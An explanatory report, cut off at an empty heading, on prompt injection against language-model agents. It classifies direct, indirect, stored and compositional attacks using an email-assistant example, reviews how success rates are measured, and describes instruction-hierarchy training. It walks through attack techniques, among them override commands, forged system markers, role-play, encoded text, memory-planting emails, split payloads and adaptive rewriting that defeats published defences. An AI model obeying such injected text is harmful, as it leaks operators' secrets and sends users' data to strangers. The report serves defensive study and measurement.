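# Direct, Indirect, Stored and Compositional Prompt Injection: How Each Works and Where Each Is Heading

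## What prompt injection is and how the four classes differ

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, an AI system that generates text in response to text. The attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows the instructions in it instead of those from its user or operator (whoever runs the application). For example, a customer-service bot may reveal its confidential setup, or an assistant with access to a mailbox may forward private documents to a stranger. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023, as Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *SoK*, a study of how attackers construct such text.

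A company might give an accounts clerk an email assistant that can search and read the clerk's inbox, send mail, and save short notes to a memory that the software reloads at the start of each later session. An attacker can reach this assistant in several different ways, all of which depend on the same property of the underlying model.

### Why the attack exists

When the clerk types a request, the software assembles one long text, called the model's context. It contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the saved notes, the clerk's message and, a little later, the emails. The software converts the context into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and the model generates its output from the whole sequence.

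The software marks where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model follows them only to the extent that it was trained to. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's values to the database separately, but a language model has no second input for untrusted data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the transformer architecture behind today's language models, which processes instructions and untrusted data in the same context.

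Developers have rules about whose text should take priority. Damianakis and Psounis condense several vendors' documents into a ranking. The model maker's hard rules come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the operator's prompt and the user's message. Web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs, messages from other agents and automatically extracted memories have no authority. By default, text from a lower rank must not override an instruction from a higher one, however official it sounds. The model learns this norm, but nothing in the context enforces it. One family of attacks formats the injected text to look as if it came from the system prompt.

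A filter could not reliably stop prompt injection by deleting commands from emails, because whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." This sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

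### Where attacker text enters the agent loop

An agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. At each step, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the task, the tool specifications and the results of its earlier actions, then generates either a reply or a structured request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs any requested tool and adds the result to the context.

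1. **Request.** The software loads the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the saved notes, then adds the clerk's message. Attacker text can enter through the message, if the person typing is the attacker. It can enter through the notes, if someone got a malicious one saved in an earlier session. It can also enter through a tool description that an outside supplier wrote.
2. **Tool call.** The model requests a search of the inbox for invoices. No outside text enters here, but earlier injected text can take effect: Dong and colleagues note that it can influence which tool the model selects and what values it fills in.
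3. **Result.** The search returns six emails, and their text goes into the context. Anyone who can send the clerk an email can write to the model at this point.
4. **Next action.** The model processes the whole context again, including the results of earlier rounds, and replies, calls another tool or saves a note. Texts that arrived in different rounds now stand side by side. A note that the agent saves here will appear in step 1 of some later session.

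A chatbot without tools or memory has mainly the first of these openings. The agent loop adds more openings and lets a misleading sentence trigger an action.

Damianakis and Psounis give the formal version. They write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d a set of data segments, which may hold documents, tool outputs, web pages or memory contents. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as data. An injection places attacker-written text x either in u (direct) or in one of the segments of d (indirect). The attacker looks for the x that maximises

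Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = true],

where R is the model's response, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O in violation of the rules in force. The expression is a probability because models generate text with an element of chance, so the same x can fail once and work on the next try. Its practical counterpart is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

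### Three questions that define four classes

The formula records where the text is at the moment of the attack, but not how long it has been there or whether it arrived in one piece. Three questions cover all of this: who supplies the text, whether it remains after the session ends, and whether a single input contains the whole instruction.

**Direct injection** comes from the person using the system. The clerk types a message meant to make the assistant drop the operator's rules and print its system prompt, so the operator is the victim. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) found that simple handcrafted inputs could misdirect GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. They tested goal hijacking, in which the model prints a phrase of the attacker's choosing instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking, in which it reveals its system prompt. *Survey of Vulnerabilities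 in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that they also found models highly sensitive to delimiters and escape characters, as one would expect if the boundaries in a prompt are only more text.

In **indirect injection**, an outsider places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. For example, a stranger sends the clerk a fake invoice containing an instruction to forward a supplier contract to an outside address, and the agent reads it when the clerk makes a routine request for a summary of the day's mail. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea at a time when work on such attacks assumed that the user was the one prompting the model. It showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser.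 NIST distinguishes the two classes by what the attacker needs, which is query access (the ability to submit prompts) for a direct attack and control of a resource that the model will later ingest for an indirect one.

**Stored injection** puts the instructions into state that the system keeps. In a variant that Chang and colleagues use, an invoice contains an instruction to save a rule in the agent's memory. The rule is to send the attacker a copy of every invoice. If the clerk only wants a summary, the attacker may receive nothing that day. When the clerk asks the agent to send an invoice a week later, the software loads the saved rule and the agent also sends a copy to the attacker.

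**Compositional injection** splits the instructions across several inputs, none of which contains them in full. For example, the stranger sends one email giving a new address for the accounts archive and another asking for paid invoices to be copied to the archive. Each looks like routine office mail, and only an agent that has read both will send the invoices to the stranger.

| Class | Who supplies the text | Does it outlast the session? | Does one input carry the whole instruction? | In the email assistant |
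|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The user | Either | Either | The clerk types a message to extract the system prompt |
| Indirect | An outsider | Either | Either | A fake invoice contains an instruction to forward a contract |
| Stored | Either | Yes | Either | An email plants a lasting rule about invoices in memory |
| Compositional | Either | Either | No | Two harmless-looking emails combine into one instruction |

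The word "either" is repeated because the classes overlap. Each piece of injected text is direct or indirect, depending on who supplied it, and an attack of either kind can also be stored, compositional or both. For instance, if the clerk persuaded the assistant to remember a rule that lifts one of the operator's restrictions, the attack would be direct and stored.

An attack can also be indirect, stored and compositional at once. Suppose the assistant saves the archive's new address from the first email as a note. Two weeks later, in another session, a second email arrives with the request to copy invoices to the archive. The attack is indirect because an outsider wrote both emails, stored because the address was kept in memory, and compositional because neither email would have worked alone. Counts by class can therefore include the same attack more than once, so adding them up would overstate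 the total.

### Hard cases

An injection is stored once its text has been saved in the agent's own state, regardless of how long it has existed elsewhere. A web page can carry hidden instructions for years, and a malicious email can sit in the inbox for months before the assistant opens it, but both are indirect because the agent reads the text from outside its own state each time. Greshake and colleagues classify these by delivery, with web pages as a passive method, since the attacker waits for a search or a visit, and emails as an active one. A practical way to tell stored from indirect injection is to see whether deleting the original stops the attack. Deleting an unread email does. Once the assistant has saved a rule from the email, Chang and colleagues point out, deleting the email may change nothing, and the rule may return in later sessions as trusted guidance even though it came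 from a stranger.

An injection involving a company's document collection can be indirect or stored. If the attacker's file is on a public website, the injection is indirect. If the system has copied the file into its own knowledge store and uses that store to answer questions in later sessions, the injection is stored.

Text that the user pastes is harder to classify. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website added a malicious prompt to text that visitors copied, which some could then paste into ChatGPT. This attack is indirect because the user is the victim and did not write the prompt, even though it arrives in the user's message as a direct injection would. The vendor ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled is consistent with this, since it gives text quoted inside a user's message no authority, the same as a web page.

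Whether an injection is compositional doesn't depend on how many actions follow it. Chang and colleagues describe a coding agent that opens an attacker's web page while investigating a software bug. The page contains instructions to start a local web server with the agent's working files, open that server to the public internet and send the attacker its address. These instructions require at least three actions, but they form a single payload (the text, or set of texts, that carries the injected instructions) because one page contains them all. The attack would be compositional if the page contained only the instruction to start the local server and linked to another page with the instruction to open it to the internet.

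Greshake and colleagues describe a short injection whose only purpose is to make the model fetch a larger one from elsewhere, which is a borderline case of compositional injection. The attack is compositional if each text holds something the other lacks. If the fetched text contains the complete attack, the short one only delivers it, and the case is better treated as a single indirect injection.

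### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for example by using role-play to make it produce material it was trained to refuse. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and the early literature did not clearly distinguish them. Greshake and colleagues, for example, counted attacks that circumvent content restrictions as prompt injection.

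Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and a prompt injection by its mechanism, attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Under their definitions, a role-play trick against a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks only the application's rules. An attack can also be both, as when injected text overrides a system prompt to obtain forbidden content. NIST instead classifies jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack.

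The distinction matters for the email assistant. Forwarding an invoice is part of its ordinary work, so safety training would not teach it to refuse. The action is wrong here because of who asked for it, and a model that refuses every dangerous request could still send the clerk's invoices to a stranger.

### Other ways of dividing the field

The four classes are a working division. NIST and OWASP rely mainly on direct and indirect injection, and Damianakis and Psounis find that the standard lists share little beyond that split. NIST also defines its terms slightly more narrowly than everyday usage does. It calls an attack a direct prompting attack when the attacker is the system's primary user, and reserves "direct prompt injection" for direct prompting attacks in which the user's instructions are combined with higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt.

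OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its list of language-model risks on August 3, 2026, and maintains another list for agents. According to the software vendor Respan, OWASP assigns a risk to the first list when the model is a component inside an application, and to the agent list once the model has tools and memory that persists between sessions. A stored injection in the email assistant would fall near that border, where OWASP advises reading both lists.

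Other papers add a class for attacks that move between agents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges attacks on a scale from direct injection in 2022 to multi-agent attacks from 2025 onward, but notes that the levels can occur together. Under the three questions above, an injection that one agent passes to another is still indirect for the receiving agent.

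One could also object that four classes are too many. Damianakis and Psounis treat poisoned memory and messages between agents as new channels for familiar kinds of text. That is reasonable for classifying how attackers word an injection, since the sentence that fools the model may be the same in an email and in a saved note. Chang and colleagues treat lasting changes to the agent and the splitting of payloads as separate dimensions in their nine-dimension taxonomy, because each changes what a defence has to observe. A filter that inspects emails one at a time may pass both halves of a compositional attack, and protecting against a stored attack requires controlling what the agent writes to its memory and how it later uses that memory.

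## How success and prevalence are measured

People use "prevalence" for at least four quantities. An **attempt** is a payload that an attacker sends or publishes. An **encounter** happens when an agent reads that payload. A **success** is an encounter in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and **harm** is what the victim loses as a result.

Suppose strangers send the clerk's company 500 emails with hidden instructions in one week. The spam filter stops 460, and the assistant reads the other 40 and obeys two. One of the two makes it forward a public price list, so only the other does any harm. The company could accurately report 500 attacks, a 5% success rate (two of the 40 emails the assistant read) or one harmful incident.

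### How reading volume and success rates combine

For attacks that arrive in content, the expected number of successes is a product of three factors:

expected successes = items read × share of items carrying a payload × success rate

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of encounters. To use invented numbers, suppose agents read one billion web pages in a month, 8 pages in every million carry a payload, and agents obey 1% of the payloads they read. That makes 8,000 encounters and 80 successes.

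Now suppose agents read ten times as many pages, while better training halves the success rate to 0.5%. There are then 80,000 encounters and 400 successes, five times as many successes as before. To keep successes at 80, the success rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

The share in the formula must be the share of what agents read, which may differ from the share of all web pages because agents visit some sites far more than others. The success rate must be an average over the payloads agents actually encounter, many of which may be crude. The formula also leaves out harm, and eighty successes against agents that can only write summaries could do less damage than one success against an agent that can pay invoices.

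The other classes need small changes. For direct injection, the items are users' messages. A stored injection can take effect many times after a single encounter, so the malicious notes that agents save should be counted separately from the later actions they cause. For compositional injection, an encounter occurs only when the agent has read every piece, so counting each page that holds one piece would overstate the total.

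### What an attack success rate counts

Studies differ in what they count as a success and as an attempt in calculating attack success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest whose entrants made 271,588 distinct tries. After seeing the agent's response to each try, entrants submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of tries or 12.8% of submissions. The paper divides by tries, which is more cautious because entrants discarded most of their failures before submitting.

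Other studies count goals instead of attempts, and score a goal as achieved if any of several attempts works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a jailbreak example to show how much this can matter. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for a rival method, but the first figure allowed 392 responses per harmful request and the second allowed one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

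Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, 50 times each with increased sampling randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. The best jailbreak in a large published comparison had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts rather than its design.

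Scoring is the other source of disagreement. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which repeating unchanged requests gave a 100% success rate when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review.

A judge's mistakes change the measured rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes that the judge recognises + (1 − true rate) × share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes

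A judge's false positives matter most when attacks rarely work. If the true success rate is 0.5%, and the judge catches every success but also counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.5%, and two thirds of the reported successes are errors. High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems that both fail half the time, but it scores one at 46% and the other at 60% because its mistakes differ between them.

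One advantage of testing agents is that software can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. In most of the contest's scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues combined such a check with a language model that graded whether the agent's final reply hid the attack from the user. An attack that caused the harmful action but was revealed in the reply therefore counted as a failure, so their success rate is lower than it would be if they had counted harmful actions alone.

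### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of k = 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. An attacker who can send 100 emails would therefore probably succeed at least once against a model that resists 99% of attacks.

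Real attempts are not independent, and the formula tends to overstate the risk to a single target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The formula would predict success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

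A likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose one task in ten lets an attack through 10% of the time and the other nine never do. The average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on every task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the easy tasks and failed on the rest, which is 10% of tasks instead of the 63% expected if every task had a 1% success rate.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives the mathematics for requests that seek harmful material. It assumes that the success probability varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. If the attacker picks a new request at random each time, the simple formula holds, with p equal to the average, α/(α + β). If the attacker keeps trying the same request, the chance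 that every attempt fails shrinks only in proportion to k^(−α) once k is large. With α = 0.25, for example, ten times as many attempts would cut that chance by about 44%.

The right calculation therefore depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who will take any company's invoices can spread attempts over thousands of agents and will find the ones that are easy to attack, but one who wants the clerk's supplier contract has to attack the clerk's own assistant, however hard that is.

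Attempts also affect each other over time. An attacker who learns why one email failed can write a better one, which raises p, while a company that notices the attempts can block the sender, which lowers it. When 100 agents running the same model read the same malicious page, the result is closer to one attack repeated 100 times than to 100 different attacks. Repeats of the same attack can still have different outcomes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, some failed.

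### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed benchmark runs the same attacks against every model or defence, so it is easy to run and repeat. An adaptive test lets the attacker revise the attack in response to how the target or its defence behaves. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing prompt injection benchmarks and found that all of them used fixed attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using a method suited to each. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Each method repeatedly generated candidate attacks, tried them on the defended model, and used the scores to produce better candidates. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

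Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and personal tasks for agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them. An automated search that rewrote the attacks raised this to over 95% for both. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the malicious action appears to be part of carrying out that request.

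Geng and colleagues found a similar gap. PISanitizer, a defence that removes suspected instructions from a document before the model reads it, let through an average of 4% of attacks built from a fixed template and 86% of adaptive ones. Their adaptive attack starts by rewriting the payload in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. An attacking model then makes the wording subtler if the defence detects the payload, or more forceful if the target doesn't follow it.

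These results are strong evidence that a low score on a fixed test does not establish that a defence is secure, but weaker evidence about what happens to ordinary users. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker gets up to ten rounds against the defended agent and sees its responses and, in some cases, the defence's explanation. By contrast, a stranger who emails the clerk's assistant may never see a reply. An adaptive test estimates what a determined attacker with good access could achieve, while a fixed test estimates how often known attacks still succeed.

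Very low attack success rates on fixed tests are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2.3%. They are not, and an attacker would look for scenarios the testers left out.

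### What each method can see

| Method | Quantity it measures | Main bias | Classes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Success per encounter | Models and defences may improve only on the known attacks | Stored and compositional, unless designed for them |
| Adaptive red-teaming | Success per encounter for a determined attacker | The result depends on the attacker's budget and access | Stored, if the test agent has no lasting memory; compositional, if the attacker controls one input |
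| Public competition | Success per encounter | Skill and effort vary between entrants and targets | Stored and compositional, if each attack gets one input and one turn |
| Web crawl | Attempts on public pages | Detection errors, and no record of which pages agents read | Direct, stored and most compositional |
| Product telemetry | Attempts and encounters that the developer detects | It covers one product, and missed attacks leave no alert | Compositional, and the later effects of stored |
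| Advisories and bug bounties | None of the four; they show that an attack route exists | Numbers follow researchers' attention and vendors' rules | Direct, where a vendor does not treat it as a security flaw |
| Incident reports | Harm | Someone has to notice the harm, trace it and disclose it | Stored and compositional, whose causes are hard to trace |

Public competitions bring in human ingenuity, which still matters. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, whose entrants succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attack always failed. But a few skilled people can account for much of the result, and entrants can choose which targets to attack.

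Success rates also depend on the rules of the test. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, entrants could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually can't. They controlled a single input, and the agent had a single turn to respond. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within one turn, and they don't cover attacks that build up over several turns.

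The software developer Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which people tried to get an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. He takes this as a sign that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could cause irreversible damage. The result does not prove that the assistant is safe, because it reflects only what those entrants could do under those conditions, and a more skilled attacker might write something that none of them tried.

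A **web crawl** downloads a large sample of public pages and searches them for text addressed to AI models. It can find payloads that no agent has read yet, but it doesn't show whether any agent obeyed them. False alarms are a serious problem because payloads are rare. If 8 pages in a million carry a payload, a detector that wrongly flags one clean page in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 8 real finds, so people have to check the results by hand. A crawl also misses private email, the messages users type and agents' memory.

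**Product telemetry**, the logs a developer collects from its own service, comes closest to measuring encounters. A developer could in principle record what its agents read, what its detector flagged and what the agents did next. But what counts as an attack depends on the detector, so improving it can raise the number of recorded attacks even if attackers are doing nothing new.

**Vulnerability advisories** are public notices of flaws in products, and **bug bounties** are payments to people who report such flaws. Both can be excellent evidence that an attack works on a real product, often with the steps needed to reproduce it. Their number is a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because an advisory may describe a flaw that criminals never used or one they used for months, and the count rises when more researchers look for flaws.

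Of these sources, only **incident reports** start from harm that has occurred. They are likely to undercount it, because users tend to see only the agent's final reply, and an attack can make that reply look normal. To recognize a stored injection, for example, the victim would have to connect a misdirected invoice today with an email from last month. People may also mistake an attack for an employee's error or an ordinary software fault.

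### What the benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues, led from Microsoft and the University of New South Wales, examined how many of the possible kinds of attack are covered by existing benchmarks. Their taxonomy describes each attack by nine properties, each with two categories. Attacks in the right-hand column's categories generally take more work to construct or need extra features in the target system, though they are not always harder to detect.

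| Property | Basic category | Other category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system distrusts it | The system trusts it |
| Fragmentation | One payload | Several payloads |
| Visibility to the user | Visible | Hidden |
| Readability once exposed | Plain | Needs decoding or translation |
| Condition for activation | None | Waits for a stated condition |
| Agent's lasting state | Unchanged | Changed, for example through memory |
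| Relation to the user's task | Off topic | On topic |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or replies |
| User's original task | Disrupted | Still completed |

The team classified the attacks in nine benchmarks and found that the typical attack was visible, readable, unconditional and in one piece, and did not modify the agent's memory. Memory-modifying attacks appeared mainly in two specialised benchmarks, Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo. Multi-payload attacks, which correspond to compositional injection, appeared mainly in StepJack, which tests agents that operate a graphical interface. There is therefore little basis for estimating how often compositional attacks would succeed against other agents, such as email assistants.

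A large benchmark can still lack variety. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 unique attacks on an email assistant, but they cover only four scenarios. Chang and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily add encoded text to a benchmark's existing attacks, but they usually need a new test environment to add attacks that modify memory or use several payloads.

They also checked whether properties occurred together. Nine properties make 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. Of these, 19 (13.2%) were not tested by any benchmark. Most of the untested combinations involved only the less common categories, listed in the right-hand column. Of the 36 combinations made up entirely of those categories, 15 (41.7%) were untested, compared with 4 of the other 108.

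Even these figures are generous, because a combination counts as covered if a single benchmark includes it. They are also based on pairs of properties, while a full description of an attack has nine properties, giving 512 possible profiles. The taxonomy excludes direct injection, so the audit doesn't measure how well benchmarks cover it.

To see whether the gaps matter, the team took 40 AgentDojo cases in which attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had never succeeded. They had another model rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, on topic and aimed only at content. Seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 32% by chance alone, and some of the rewritten cases also had different user tasks or success criteria. Even so, the experiment strongly suggests that a 0% success rate can reflect the choice of attacks.

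### What a valid trend needs

A fall in the success rate shows that models have become more resistant only if the tests kept the tasks, the attacker's effort and the scoring constant.

Measured success rates also depend on the setting in which the agent works. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A developer that tested coding one year and graphical interfaces the next could therefore report a large rise in successful attacks even if the model had not changed.

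Changing benchmarks causes the same problem. The older Gray Swan test gave a single-attempt rate of 4.7% for Opus 4.5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a rate of 0.2% for Opus 5 on a newer benchmark. The news aggregator TechFeed reports that Anthropic retired the older one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The drop from 4.7% to 0.2% therefore reflects both a better model and a different test. It is safer to compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, which scored 0.5% on the newer benchmark.

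Testers can keep the attacker's effort constant by fixing the number of attempts, the time and the feedback that the attacker gets, and letting the attacker develop new attacks for each model. This is better than reusing the same attacks, because developers can train models on published attacks, so success on an old list may fall while new attacks work as well as before. Automated attackers also improve, so testers need to run the new attacker against older models too. Otherwise, a stronger attacker could hide a real improvement in the models.

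Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest regularly with new scenarios and current models. This would keep the test difficult, but the results will show a trend only if some models or scenarios are carried over between rounds.

Comparing developers is harder still. VentureBeat found in 2026 that Anthropic published success rates for four settings and several attempt counts. OpenAI published a single score for one setting, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe its own test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

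Independent tests don't necessarily agree with each other either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered different risks, including harmful requests from users as well as prompt injection. A model's place in a general safety ranking is weak evidence of its resistance to injected instructions.

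The same conditions apply to evidence from outside the laboratory. A rise in malicious pages is more informative if the researchers sampled the web the same way and used the same detector both times. If they improve the detector, they can run the new version on the pages they saved earlier to separate new attacks from old ones the previous version missed.

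## Direct injection: instructions typed by the user

In direct injection, the attacker opens the application as any customer would, types instructions, reads the reply and tries again with different wording. The quick feedback makes these attacks easy to attempt, and the attacker doesn't need to plant an email or web page. However, the application can identify the text as coming from the user, and developers can use that when they train the model.

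### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

Perez and Ribeiro tested their two aims on 35 applications of the kind developers could build on OpenAI's models, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*. Each application's prompt had a slot for the user's text, and Perez and Ribeiro typed the attack there. One of their prompt-leaking examples disguised the command as a spell-checking request.

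The goal-hijacking tests had the model print a harmless phrase as a stand-in for whatever a real attacker wants, but a leaked prompt can be valuable in itself. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, point out that system prompts may contain business logic, passwords or safety rules, and that knowing the prompt can help with other attacks. For instance, someone who has read the refund rules in the prompt of a shop's chatbot knows which exception to claim.

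### The main forms

The simplest way to leak a prompt is to ask for it, and *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) describes several ways to strengthen the request. A plain override adds a command to disregard earlier instructions. Some attackers make the command look official by imitating the markers around a real system prompt. In a large 2025 competition, discussed below, variants of this trick worked against every model and for every target behaviour. Some entrants wrote a complete replacement prompt, while others only added an exception to one rule. Entrants also forged reasoning in which the model had already approved the request.

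Role-play gives the model a part in which the forbidden action seems appropriate. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the operator had set up a character that talked almost only about sport climbing, and the attacker told it that it now guarded a life-saving system and had to grant access. Attackers can also encode a request by replacing letters with digits, symbols or look-alike characters. The model can still interpret the text, but a filter that searches for familiar wording may miss it.

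In gradual escalation, the attacker spreads the attack over a conversation, starting with ordinary questions and using each answer to prepare the next request. One competition entrant used several turns to make a medical assistant open and disclose another patient's records. If no single message contains the whole instruction, such an attack is compositional as well as direct. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of recorded direct and indirect injections and found that they usually combined several techniques.

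### Who is harmed

When the attacker is the user, the victim is usually the operator. The agent may leak its instructions, misuse the operator's tools or make commitments the operator never wanted. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user tells a car dealer's bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. In one competition scenario, a pharmaceutical sales agent's rules set a fair price of $35 for a vial of insulin, and entrants had to make the agent sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each.

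Direct injection can also harm third parties. The medical assistant could access the records of 100 patients, and its system prompt instructed it to look up only the current user's. A successful attack exposed another patient's medical history, although the operator would presumably be held responsible for the breach.

The harm a direct injection can do depends on what the agent can do that the user can't. The accounts clerk can already read their own inbox, so tricking the email assistant into displaying an email gains them nothing. But the medical assistant could open records that its user had no right to see. Its operator could have enforced that limit in ordinary software by having the lookup tool reject any patient number except the current user's. This suits direct injection because the software can identify who is typing.

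### How instruction-hierarchy training works

Operators can't write a software check for every rule, so the model also has to learn whose instructions take priority. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction-hierarchy training to teach this.

The training starts from a ranking. Their original order put the system prompt first, the user's message next and tool outputs last. OpenAI later added a level for the application's developer between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Going down the ranking, the set of acceptable responses becomes

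Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it should. If the user asks for the PIN, the model can't follow both, so it should disregard the user's request.

Wallace and colleagues then built training examples. For examples without a conflict, they split up a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and put the pieces at different levels of the ranking. They trained the model to write the same poem as if all the pieces had been in the system prompt. For examples with a conflict, another model wrote operator rules and user messages designed to break them. The correct answer was usually the one the model would have given without seeing the user's message, or a refusal where that was impossible.

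Fixed examples teach the model about attacks that someone has already written, so Guo and colleagues generate conflicts during training. Each task has a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a blank space for a lower-priority message. An attacking model without safety training writes a message, gets the response from the model being trained, and revises the message until the attacker stops or uses up its budget. As the trained model improves, the attacker has to find harder conflicts.

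In the last step, the model in training answers each finished conflict several times, a short program rewards each answer that obeys the high-priority instruction, and reinforcement learning makes the successful answers more likely. Guo and colleagues use programs because a language model acting as judge can be fooled into giving undeserved rewards. They also keep the underlying tasks simple so that the attacker can't win by making the task too difficult, for example by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words.

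A model could earn high rewards on these conflicts by refusing anything suspicious. To prevent this, some tasks contain a harmless request that the attacker has rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure. When the team left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. A developer who reported only attack success rates would have preferred the resulting model, even though its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals was worse, at 83.1% instead of 95.0%.

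Both projects found that the training carried over to new situations. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that its defence against prompt extraction improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, and its average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It did slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

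### Why the ranking suits this class

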